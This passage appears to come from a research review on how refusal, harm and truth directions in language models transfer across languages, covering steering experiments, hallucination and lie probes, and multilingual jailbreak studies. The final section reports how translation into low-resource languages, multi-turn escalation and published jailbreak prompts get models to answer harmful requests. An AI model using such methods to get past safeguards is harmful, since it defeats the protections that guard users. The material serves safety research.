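A dose that suits B would make the model refuse 40% of harmless English prompts, so the two languages can't share one dose. Even at its best dose, B does worse than English, because its average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are only 2.5 units apart instead of 4. A dose can make up for B's lower scores overall, but it can't widen that gap. If the model refused harmful prompts in B as often as it does in English, it would also refuse 31% of harmless prompts in B.

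Aziz and colleagues describe the change in real models as a downward shift, which could mean either problem. Their AUROCs suggest that the gap between harmful and harmless prompts also narrows, at least in some languages. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.85 puts the two averages only about 1.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 4 for English in the toy model. Weak recognition therefore explains part of the failure in such a language, even when the harmless prompts are easy to distinguish from harmful ones.

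A language can need a larger dose even if its harm signal is as strong as in English. Imagine a language D with the same scores as English, but in which the model refuses only when the score is above 5. It would refuse just 16% of harmful prompts, and adding 3 units would restore the English results exactly. D needs a larger dose because the link between signal and refusal is faulty, whereas B needs one because its signal is weak. The scores before any intervention distinguish the two cases, and the low scores that Aziz and colleagues found look more like B's.

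Adding the English direction had a limited effect in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova attributes this to weak alignment between these languages' representations and those of English, but adding the direction at too low a strength would have the same result.

### Prompts that a large dose doesn't fix

If low scores were the whole problem, raising them into the English range should restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues came close to testing this in their six low-resource languages. They trained a small classifier on the models' activations, giving it 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Whenever the classifier flagged a prompt, they added the pooled direction. The amount they added equalled the distance from the lower quartile of harmless scores to the upper quartile of harmful scores in high-resource languages, so even a prompt with a fairly low harmless score would end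 up among the higher harmful ones.

The classifier missed some of the harmful prompts that the models still did not refuse. It flagged the rest, but adding the direction did not make the models refuse them.

| Model | Harmful prompts still not refused | Share missed by the classifier | Share flagged but not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 32% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9% | 94% | 6% |
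| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 50% | 50% |

The share of remaining failures that the classifier's misses account for also varies by language. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts in Qwen, but Qwen still failed to refuse 52% of all harmful prompts after the direction was added. In Burmese, the classifier's misses accounted for 89% of Qwen's remaining failures. On the IndoSafety prompts, the classifier missed only 5% to 6% in each model, but after the direction was added, Qwen still failed to refuse 28% of prompts and Llama 38%.

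Where the score was high and the model still didn't refuse, the link between registering harm and refusing may be broken, but in some cases the model may have decided to refuse and failed to write the refusal. Aziz and colleagues told their automatic judge to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined, and a strong push could easily garble the output of a model that writes Amharic poorly. The classifier is also separate from the model. It learned from labelled examples and could combine ten directions, so it may detect harm from information that the model never uses for refusal.

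Small models may also fail to understand the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of a request 99.2% of the time in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the time in four lower-resource languages. A model can hardly judge the harmfulness of a request it doesn't understand. According to the paper, a reply without harmful content isn't necessarily a refusal, because the model may have misunderstood the request or produced unusable text.

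### The late refusal signal in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan argue in more detail that the link between registering harm and refusing is broken. They compared two directions in Sarvam-30B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The harm direction came from their 100 matched pairs of prompts in six languages, and the refusal direction was the average difference between replies that refuse and replies that comply.

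The two directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. The length of the difference between refusing and complying grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. Some of that growth isn't specific to refusal, since activations at layer 18 are unusually large in general. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal in its late ones, and that the gap between languages arises after detection.

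The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, but that doesn't explain why a model can register harm and still not refuse. A layer can read one direction and write its result along another, so registering harm can cause refusal even if the two directions are perpendicular. The figures for individual languages also contradict this explanation. At layer 11, the cosine between the directions was 0.04 in English and 0.15 in Tamil. If a low cosine prevented refusals, English should have the most failures.

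Their next experiment tested whether strengthening the harm signal makes the model refuse. They added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to estimate the probability of a refusal word at each later layer. The figures are natural logarithms of these probabilities.

| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the addition | −6.05 | −10.60 | −17.51 | −38.39 |
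| With the addition | −4.35 | −8.98 | −16.89 | −39.70 |
| Change | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

The addition made a refusal word more than five times as likely at layer 10, but had no such effect by the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan say the boost fades within about two layers, but their figures show nearly all of it remaining at layer 12 and about a third at layer 14.

This may be weak evidence about refusal, because a probability with a logarithm of −38 is practically zero with or without the addition. A reasoning model normally starts with its reasoning, so a refusal word is an unlikely next token even if the model later refuses. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that the deep layers of reasoning models favour openings such as "Okay" over refusal words, whether or not the final answer is harmful.

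Adding the harm direction again at every generated token worked much better. This is the steering that restored refusals in 65% of cases and blocked 4% of harmless prompts. A random direction of the same length restored about 13%. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% figure runs from 50% to 78%, which implies a small sample of about 45 prompts. In a separate comparison of layers, the method restored 93% of refusals at layer 8 and 80% at layer 10, but only 29% at layer 14. The harm signal seems to influence the decision to refuse mostly before layer 12.

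Kompella and Mahajan read this as evidence that the model carries out the refusal over many tokens instead of in one pass. We would also expect this result if the model recognized the harm only weakly. The harm vectors in the Indian languages are shorter than the English one, and strengthening the harm signal early in the network restored most of the refusals. If the link between detecting harm and refusing were badly broken, a stronger signal should have helped much less.

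### Experts that write the refusal

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same MLP at a given layer. In Sarvam-30B, each layer after the first has 128 MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks six of them for each token and combines their outputs. An additional shared expert processes every token.

To find out which parts of the model produce the refusal, Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each layer's experts and attention raised or lowered the score of a refusal word. Nearly all of the net effect was at layer 18, where the experts raised the score by 9.5 and attention lowered it by 8.9. They then changed the strength of each part and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

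Halving the attention output at layer 18 restored refusals for 54% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered. This raised perplexity by only 9% and made the model refuse one of 35 harmless prompts. Cutting the attention output to a quarter restored refusals for only 37% and nearly doubled perplexity. Doubling the experts' output stopped three of six harmful answers, but the model produced degraded text instead of clean refusals, and perplexity more than doubled. Tripling the shared expert's output restored no refusals and raised perplexity 24-fold. Editing individual attention heads had almost no effect.

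Halving attention at the last layer restored refusals without strengthening the harm signal in the middle layers. This is the study's best evidence that the problem arises after the model detects harm, but it doesn't show that last-layer attention causes the gap between languages. Kompella and Mahajan averaged their estimates over prompts that the model refused and did not report whether attention opposes refusal more strongly in Hindi than in English. Attention may oppose refusal equally in every language, with only the English harm signal strong enough to overcome it.

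They propose that the language gap comes from the choice of experts. For each language and layer, they listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly correlated with whether a prompt was harmful. They then compared the English list with the list for each Indian language using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. The average similarity was 0.43 at layer 11, which is what two lists would score if they shared six of their ten experts. By layer 18 it had dropped to 0.03, about what random lists would give.

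The drop may have little to do with harm. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary translated text in four models and found that the models generally use the same experts across languages in the middle layers, but much less so in the first and last. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for English, Chinese and Arabic. Late layers have to produce words in a particular language, so some specialisation is expected there.

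Kompella and Mahajan argue that the loss is specific to harm, because the experts for particular categories of harm still overlapped at layer 18, with a similarity of 0.12, or only about two shared experts out of ten. Noise could also produce the drop. With 200 prompts per language, chance alone would give the top ten of 128 experts correlations of at least about 0.12, so a weak harm signal at layer 18 would leave the lists close to random. The model also wrote 90% to 95% of its reasoning in English characters when it answered prompts in Indian languages. If the lists describe how it processes the prompt, they may not show which experts it uses later to produce a refusal.

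*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that languages share safety features most in the middle layers, but safety signals are strongest in other layers. It also found that how much the languages share depends on the model's architecture.

### What recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B

Kompella and Mahajan repeated parts of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from a different developer. It answered 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Late experts again pushed towards refusal (at layer 47), and attention pushed against it equally strongly (at layer 40). The overlap in harm-related experts again peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance by the end.

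Changing the strength of these parts had less effect. Strengthening the experts raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points, to 59%, and going further made the output incoherent. Reducing attention barely affected perplexity, but Kompella and Mahajan do not claim that it restored refusals as easily as in Sarvam. They describe the right angle between the harm and refusal directions as specific to the model.

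They used Qwen3 without a reasoning trace, so the evidence that refusal builds up over many tokens still comes only from Sarvam. Other reasoning models vary considerably. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that the decision to refuse can come at any point in the reasoning, and found that removing a refusal direction worked less reliably in four reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that some poorly aligned reasoning models show a strong intention to refuse throughout their reasoning but lose it in the last few tokens before the answer. This is a clear case of a broken link between registering harm and refusing, but better-aligned models showed little or no such drop.

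### Weak recognition or a broken link

Comparing English and Amharic prompts with the same harmfulness score would be a direct way to separate the explanations. If the model refused them equally often, the gap in refusals would come from low scores in Amharic, as in language B. If it still refused the Amharic prompts less often, a step after the model registers harm would be failing, as in language D. None of these studies reports that comparison, although Aziz and colleagues have the scores and refusals needed to make it.

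*Minionese* attempts a similar classification in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. It trains a separate probe for each of 18 languages instead of relying on an English one. In its third resource tier, which includes Hindi and Swahili, the probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85, even where the models answered many of the harmful ones. The study calls this subthreshold activation, meaning that the model represents the harm but too little of the signal lies along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in the late layers, which suggests that the harm signal itself is lost. The study found no case in which a strong enough harm signal reached the refusal mechanism and the model suppressed it.

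This suggests that the models recognise harm only weakly in the lowest-resource languages, and that in the tier above the harm signal is present but not enough to produce a refusal. However, the high AUROCs may overstate how well the models recognise harm. The harmless twins replace phrases such as "inciting violence or harm" with "encouraging peace and support", so a probe could separate the pairs by how pleasant the words are.

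The relation between the harm and refusal signals also differs between models. *Minionese* found that languages with stronger harm signals tended to have stronger refusal signals in Qwen (correlation 0.53), but weaker ones in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). In Llama and Aya, the strength of the harm signal therefore can't by itself explain which languages lack a refusal signal.

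## Truth directions across languages

Truth directions are extracted from true and false statements rather than from harmful and harmless requests. Models learn to refuse mostly in safety training, which concentrates on English, but they learn facts from pretraining text in many languages. If Ravfogel and colleagues are right that tracking truth helps a model predict the next word, it should help in Polish as well as in English, so truth directions should transfer more easily than refusal directions. But a model can only tell true claims from false ones if it knows something about the subject, and its knowledge varies a great deal by language.

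The labels also differ between studies. Some probes predict whether a statement in the prompt is true. Others predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which researchers call hallucination detection or confidence estimation. Lie detectors predict whether the model is giving a false answer to a question it can answer correctly. A wrong answer isn't a lie if the model can't produce the right one, so a probe that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at another.

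Early work gave some reasons for caution. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger et al., 2024) separated a general truth direction from a second direction that reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements, such as "Denver is in Vietnam", can mix the two and then fail on negated ones, such as "Denver is not in Vietnam", even in English. Also in 2024, Li, Jin and colleagues compared probes across languages and, according to *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026), found stronger signals in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones.

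### The same claims in eight languages

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge the same claim equally well in different languages. They used 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The claims came from BMLAMA-53, a multilingual collection of facts. Each false claim contains a wrong name, as in "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria". Every claim follows one of 18 encyclopedic templates, although Ahmad and colleagues describe the set as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Nearly three-quarters of the claims are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages.

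They asked eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, whether each claim was true. The instruction was in the language of the claim, but the model had to answer with the English word TRUE or FALSE. The model's verdict is the difference between two logits, the numbers that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

score = logit(TRUE) − logit(FALSE)

Ahmad and colleagues evaluated the verdicts by the AUROC of this score, which doesn't change if the model leans towards one answer. They also trained logistic regression probes on intermediate-layer activations for 750 claims and tested them on the other 750.

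In Llama-3B, the Arabic verdict had an AUROC of 0.523, close to chance, while a probe on the model's activations reached 0.871. The activations therefore contained much of the information missing from the model's answer.

Each of these probes was trained and tested on claims in the same language. The Arabic result therefore shows that Arabic activations encode truth, but not that a direction extracted from English would separate true claims from false ones in Arabic. Arabic could be like language C in the two-dimensional example.

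The probe might also rely on something other than truth. The sentence templates could help it only slightly, since guessing whether a claim is true from its template alone would be right at most 53% of the time. The names are a bigger concern, because real twin cities and neighbouring countries probably appear together in text more often than false pairs do. A probe could therefore be detecting whether a pair is familiar rather than whether the claim is true.

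### Weaker encoding and poorer read-out

Averaged over the eight models, the verdicts had an AUROC of 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, a gap of 0.046 before rounding. The probes make it possible to split this gap. If P is the AUROC of the probe and V that of the verdict, then

V_en − V_other = (P_en − P_other) + [(P_other − V_other) − (P_en − V_en)]

The first term on the right measures weaker encoding, which is how much less a probe trained for the language recovers there than in English. The term in square brackets measures poorer read-out, which is how much more information is lost between the activations and the answer than in English. The English loss is subtracted because the probe always has an advantage over the model's output step, having been trained on 750 labelled claims of the same kind. The averages are 0.026 for encoding and 0.021 for read-out.

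The following split comes from the probe and verdict scores that Ahmad and colleagues report for each model. Some parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | English verdict | Other languages | Gap | Weaker encoding | Poorer read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
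| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.014 | 0.051 | −0.037 |

Poor read-out is mostly a problem in small models. It causes a drop of 0.087 in Llama-3B and almost none in Llama-70B, so the average drop of 0.021 is a poor estimate for most of the models.

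The DeepSeek row seems to contain an error. Its average of 0.861 matches the individual language scores only if it excludes Arabic (0.642). With Arabic included, the average is 0.830, the gap is 0.045, and the odd negative value shrinks to −0.006. The mean gap over all eight models then becomes 0.050, and encoding and read-out each account for about half of it.

The answer format may explain some of the read-out loss. The score compares only two English words, but a small model given an Arabic prompt might answer in Arabic. It could then score poorly even if it would give the right verdict when answering freely. All the results on these claims use this format.

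In an earlier version of the work, Ahmad and colleagues attributed the failure to the truth direction being nearly perpendicular to the direction the output step reads. They dropped this explanation after measuring the angle, which was close to 90 degrees in every language, including English, as it would be for two random vectors.

### Shifting and rotating activations towards English

If the activations contain the truth but the output step can't read it, moving them to where English activations lie might help. This is the idea behind RoSh, the correction that Ahmad and colleagues propose. With activations written as rows, it computes

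x′ = (x − m_L)R + m_en

Here m_L and m_en are the average activations for the same claims in language L and in English, and R is a matrix that rotates the activations without stretching them. (It may also reflect them.) To find R, they put the centred activations for 750 claims in language L into a matrix A, one claim per row, and those for the English versions into a matrix B. They then choose the R that brings each row of A as close as possible to its partner in B. This has an exact solution through the singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix:

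AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

Language C illustrates the correction, using harm instead of truth. Its harmless prompts average (0, −5) and its harmful ones (0, −1), so the overall average is (0, −3) if there are equal numbers of each. Subtracting that leaves (0, −2) and (0, 2). A quarter-turn clockwise, for which R has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), changes these to (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Adding the overall English average, (2, 0), gives (0, 0) and (4, 0), which match the averages of the English groups. The AUROC along the English direction rises from 0.5 to 0.998, and the English threshold now detects 98% of harmful prompts.

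A shift alone would not have helped. It would add (2, 3) to every prompt in C, and the harmful and harmless groups would both still score 2 on average.

In language B, the two groups already differ along the English direction, so only the shift matters. It has the same effect as adding 1.75 units of that direction. Shifts and rotations preserve distances, so the two groups stay as close together as before. For the same reason, the correction can't strengthen a weak encoding, though it can repair a poor read-out.

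In the real models, Ahmad and colleagues apply the correction only at the token just before the answer and at up to three layers. They compute the rotation without truth labels, but they need labels to choose the layers for each language, because they pick those that most improve AUROC on the fitting claims.

### Results and controls

The correction raised the average AUROC outside English from 0.823 to 0.859. Ahmad and colleagues report that it closed 75% of the gap on average, though including DeepSeek's Arabic scores lowers this to about 68%. Scores improved in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language. The Arabic score rose from 0.523 to 0.841 in Llama-3B, but only from 0.585 to 0.674 in Mistral-7B and from 0.642 to 0.658 in DeepSeek-67B.

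The correction raised Mistral-7B's Portuguese score from 0.646 to 0.896, well above its English score of 0.834. If the correction only removed a penalty for not being English, one would not expect Portuguese to score so far above English. Some of the gain may have little to do with language, because choosing the layers with labelled claims tuned the correction to this task, while English got no such tuning.

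The controls replace or remove one part of the method at a time. These are the average AUROCs outside English, with DeepSeek's Arabic scores apparently included:

| Change to the activations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Random shift of the same length | 0.819 |
| Correct map at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
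| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted to mismatched claims | 0.621 |

The mismatched claims are a weaker control than they appear. A random rotation already ruins the activations, so almost any wrong rotation would score badly. The result shows that the pairing matters, but comparing the method with no correction is a better way to judge how much it helps.

The unconstrained map is more informative, because it was fitted to the same correctly paired claims and still did worse than no correction. With only 750 pairs and at least 3,072 entries in each activation, a map that can stretch and shrink activations can fit those pairs closely but distort the activations of new claims. The map also deletes any part of a new activation that lies outside the space spanned by the fitting claims. That part is at most 1.7% of the activation, so most of the damage must come from the stretching. Ahmad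 and colleagues report only one strength of regularisation for this map, and stronger regularisation might improve it.

The paper correctly argues that because a rotation deletes nothing, the gain must come from information that was already in the activations. Its claim that the gain can't come from removing noise is too strong. A rotation can turn irrelevant variation away from the direction that the output step reads, which has the same effect on that step as deleting the variation.

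The correction also raised accuracy on KLAR, another multilingual test of factual knowledge. The average gain in Arabic, Dutch, Russian and Chinese was 5.6 percentage points across three models with about 8 billion parameters each.

### Hallucination detectors trained in English

Other studies have tested transfer directly by training a detector in English and applying it unchanged to another language. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* with four Mistral and Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Irion County?" in five languages, recorded the output of the last attention layer at the first token of the answer, and trained a small neural network to predict from this output whether the answer was correct. The average AUROCs for questions about capitals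 were as follows.

| Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| The language being tested | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Detectors trained in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu worked about as well as those trained in German, so the models' internal states contain a signal about correctness in these languages. English-trained detectors mostly missed it. Datta and colleagues suggest that correct and incorrect answers may be well separated in both English and Urdu, but with their positions reversed. An English detector would then be wrong nearly every time in Urdu, and its AUROC would be near 0. The actual AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, which looks more like the English direction is unrelated to correctness in Urdu.

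Transfer was much better on multiple-choice questions in the same study. For science questions in Bengali, English-trained detectors averaged about 0.62 and Bengali-trained ones 0.64. One likely reason is that the first token of the answer is a letter from A to D in every language, whereas the first token of a capital's name is in the language's own script, and models prepare to output that token in the last layer. Models share more across languages in their middle layers, so a detector there might have transferred better on capitals too.

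Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer between English and Arabic in six models, using 772 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Their detector doesn't use a direction. It takes summary statistics, such as how much the activations change from layer to layer and how confident the model is in each token, and feeds them to a small neural network. These are the AUROCs on Arabic answers:

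| Training data | ALLaM-7B | SILMA-9B | Phi-4-mini | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Transfer was complete in Phi-4-mini and failed in ALLaM and SILMA, the two models whose developers focused on Arabic. Evidently, a model can be good at a language without representing its errors in that language as it does in English. Transfer also depended on the source language. In Aya, the English-trained detector did nearly as well on Arabic as the Arabic-trained one, but the Arabic-trained detector scored only 0.57 on English, compared with 0.83 for the English-trained one.

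These results may slightly overstate transfer, because Alansari and colleagues rescaled the statistics separately for each language. That removes any overall shift between English and Arabic before the data reach the detector. A company that used an English detector unchanged would not have this advantage.

### Good ranking with the wrong confidence

Kyriakou and colleagues trained a linear probe to estimate the probability that a model's answer is correct. In their main tests, they trained the probe on French rather than English, then tested it on Spanish, Polish, Russian, Japanese and English. In Qwen3-8B, the French-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on everyday factual questions in both French and Spanish, 0.80 in Russian, 0.70 in English and 0.64 in Japanese. They also trained probes on each of the other languages, including English, and found that probes generally transferred best between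 similar languages.

The closest of these tests to a standard truth direction used the difference in means between correct and incorrect answers. Its AUROC in Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.52 to 0.83 across Spanish, Russian and Japanese. Both extremes were in Japanese, on different question sets, so the questions can matter as much as the language.

A probe can rank answers well in a new language and still give badly wrong probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.77 on the everyday questions in Spanish, not far below the 0.81 of a Spanish-trained probe. But its confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 54 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Spanish-trained probe. The model answered only 24% of these questions correctly, so most of the error must have been overconfidence. On the other set of questions, the error in Spanish was only 12 points.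 Still, Spanish is the closest of the tested languages to French, so reusing a threshold chosen in one language is risky for truth probes too, even when the languages are closely related.

The probe also did worse than a simpler method on the everyday questions in Japanese. Its AUROC was 0.64, while the probability that Qwen3-8B gave to its own answer had an AUROC of 0.81 and needed no training in any language. However, these probabilities were poorly calibrated.

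### Hindi mixed with English

The highest scores come from tests in which the probe may have learned something other than truth. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) studied Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type daily. Singh made 2,242 Hinglish questions by taking Hindi questions and their reference passages and replacing up to about 40% of the content words with English words from a dictionary. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and linear probes trained on plain English or plain Hindi predicted which answers were correct.

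Probes trained on English had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.939 on Hinglish, and probes trained on Hindi had AUROCs of 0.939 to 0.991. Singh concludes that the truth signal persists when languages are mixed. But in the same study, probes trained and tested on English reached only 0.77 to 0.84. It is strange that an English probe would detect correct answers better in Hinglish than in English.

The study's labelling method may be responsible. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, so a correct English reply to a question with a Hindi reference answer would probably count as a hallucination. By this measure, Mistral-7B was correct less than 1% of the time in Hindi and Hinglish, compared with 61% in English. A probe could predict these labels well by detecting which language or script the model is about to use. The best score, 0.991, comes from Mistral and depends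 on at most 22 correct answers.

The Hindi-trained probes also had an advantage because the Hinglish questions are altered copies of the Hindi training questions. About half of the Hinglish questions also have English counterparts in the English training data. A test on new questions, with bilingual speakers judging the answers, would show how much of the transfer remains.

### Lies about capital cities

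*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that a linear probe trained only on English lies transferred perfectly to Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German (AUROC 1.0). Nyoma instructed Qwen2.5-1.5B to give false answers about capital cities in all five languages. The probe's inputs were not the activations themselves but their similarities to the activations for 48 fixed English prompts.

The lies came from a role-playing instruction and the honest answers from plain questions, so the probe could have learned to detect role-playing requests rather than lying. A model can easily recognise such requests in Russian or Spanish. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match the length of the others, and the AUROC stayed at 1.0. This rules out prompt length as the explanation, but not role-playing.

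He partly addressed this in English with a second kind of lie, in which the model had to bluff to win a game. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family. So the two kinds share a signal, but it is weaker than the perfect scores suggest. No test changed both the language and the kind of lie.

The direction also failed to control lying. When Nyoma added it to the activations for eight questions that the model could answer, the model never gave a plausible false answer. Subtracting it while the model was lying never made it answer truthfully. This would make sense if the direction represents the role-playing instruction, although a direction can represent deception and still be useless for steering.

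### Wording and other kinds of falsehood

Wording can reveal the labels in other truth datasets too. One test set in *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) pairs the reference answer to each trivia question with a wrong answer written by a small language model, Gemma-2-2B. The two kinds of answer probably differ in length and style, so a detector could separate them without relying on whether they are true. Translation into French or Bangla would preserve many of these differences, so an AUROC that stays high across languages might reflect only style and length. Easy harmless prompts can similarly make a harmfulness direction look better than it is.

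The claims that Ahmad and colleagues used are less open to this problem, since a true claim and a false one differ only in a name. But this makes the claims very uniform, so a probe that works on them may not work on other kinds of falsehood. As Singh notes, Orgad and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset transfer poorly to datasets that require different skills. If a probe fails on a new kind of question in English, its success on translations of its training questions is weak evidence that it would work on the questions people ask in Turkish or Bengali.

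Alansari and colleagues changed the language and the dataset together. They trained detectors on English questions and tested them on HalluScore, a set of questions written to catch hallucinations in Arabic. The AUROC averaged 0.65 over the six models, compared with 0.68 for detectors trained on HalluScore itself. The loss is small, but the detectors trained on HalluScore were not very good either. Most of the answers in that set were also hallucinations, which makes the scores less certain.

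### Few tests in low-resource languages

Almost all of this evidence comes from languages with a fair amount of training text. These studies clearly tested a detector trained only on English in just two languages usually classed as low-resource, Bengali and Urdu. That detector did barely better than chance on questions about capitals, but it used only the last layer.

Alvi and colleagues also tested Amharic. Their detector combines statistics from many layers, and in Mistral-7B its AUROC fell from 0.984 in English to 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. It is unclear from their description whether they trained the detector on translated examples. The Amharic score therefore suggests that there is some signal in Amharic, but it isn't evidence that a detector trained only on English would find it.

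In these languages, the problem is harder for truth than for harmfulness because the models know fewer of the facts. In the study by Datta and colleagues, the models answered 77% of the questions about capitals correctly in English, 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. If a model has never learned a fact in a form it can use in Urdu, its activations may contain nothing about whether a claim is true, and rotating them towards English cannot add that information. If the model does know the fact, a correction like RoSh needs only a few hundred translated sentences and some truth labels to choose the layers, so researchers could try it in Amharic or Yoruba with little effort.

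## What the findings explain about jailbreaks in other languages

Refusal directions matter in practice partly because people have used other languages to jailbreak models, that is, to get them to answer requests they would normally refuse. In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages and succeeded on GPT-4 in 79% of cases, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies. The 79% counts a prompt as successful if it worked in any of several low-resource languages, so the rate for any one of them was lower.

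Translation alone has since become a much weaker attack on commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, with single prompts in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers most often, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. No other model exceeded 10% in any language.

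The 17.4% figure comes from only 47 prompts, so it represents about eight harmful answers and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 31%. The paper's comparison with the 83% that Deng and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili probably overstates the decline, because the 83% appears to come from a test that added a jailbreak instruction to each translated prompt.

Conversations that work towards a harmful request over several messages succeeded far more often, but they worked no better in other languages than in English. The models gave harmful answers in 73% of English conversations on average, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Kiswahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa. Marx and Dunaiski blame poor machine translation for the low rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa. When native speakers corrected the prompts and adapted to the models' replies, both rates rose by 12 to 13 points. But the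 English rate rose by 15 points without any translation to correct, so much of the gain probably came from having a person in the conversation.

### Open and closed models

Open models still show the older pattern. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, sent 200 plain harmful requests to six models in ten languages. These are the percentages of unsafe answers in six of the languages:

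| Model | English | Spanish | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 16.0 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 8.5 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 4.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |

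The two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are about as safe in Telugu as in English. The 70-billion-parameter Llama is nearly as unsafe in Telugu as the 8-billion one, so size alone doesn't make a model as safe in Telugu as in English. GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own, and no Swahili speaker checked its labels.

The closed models' rates also stay similar across languages only for plain requests. When Atil and colleagues added a published jailbreak prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English, but 45% of its answers in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili were unsafe. For GPT-4o, 15% of answers were unsafe in English and 82% in Bengali. A model can therefore refuse ordinary requests equally well in two languages and still be much easier to jailbreak in one of them.

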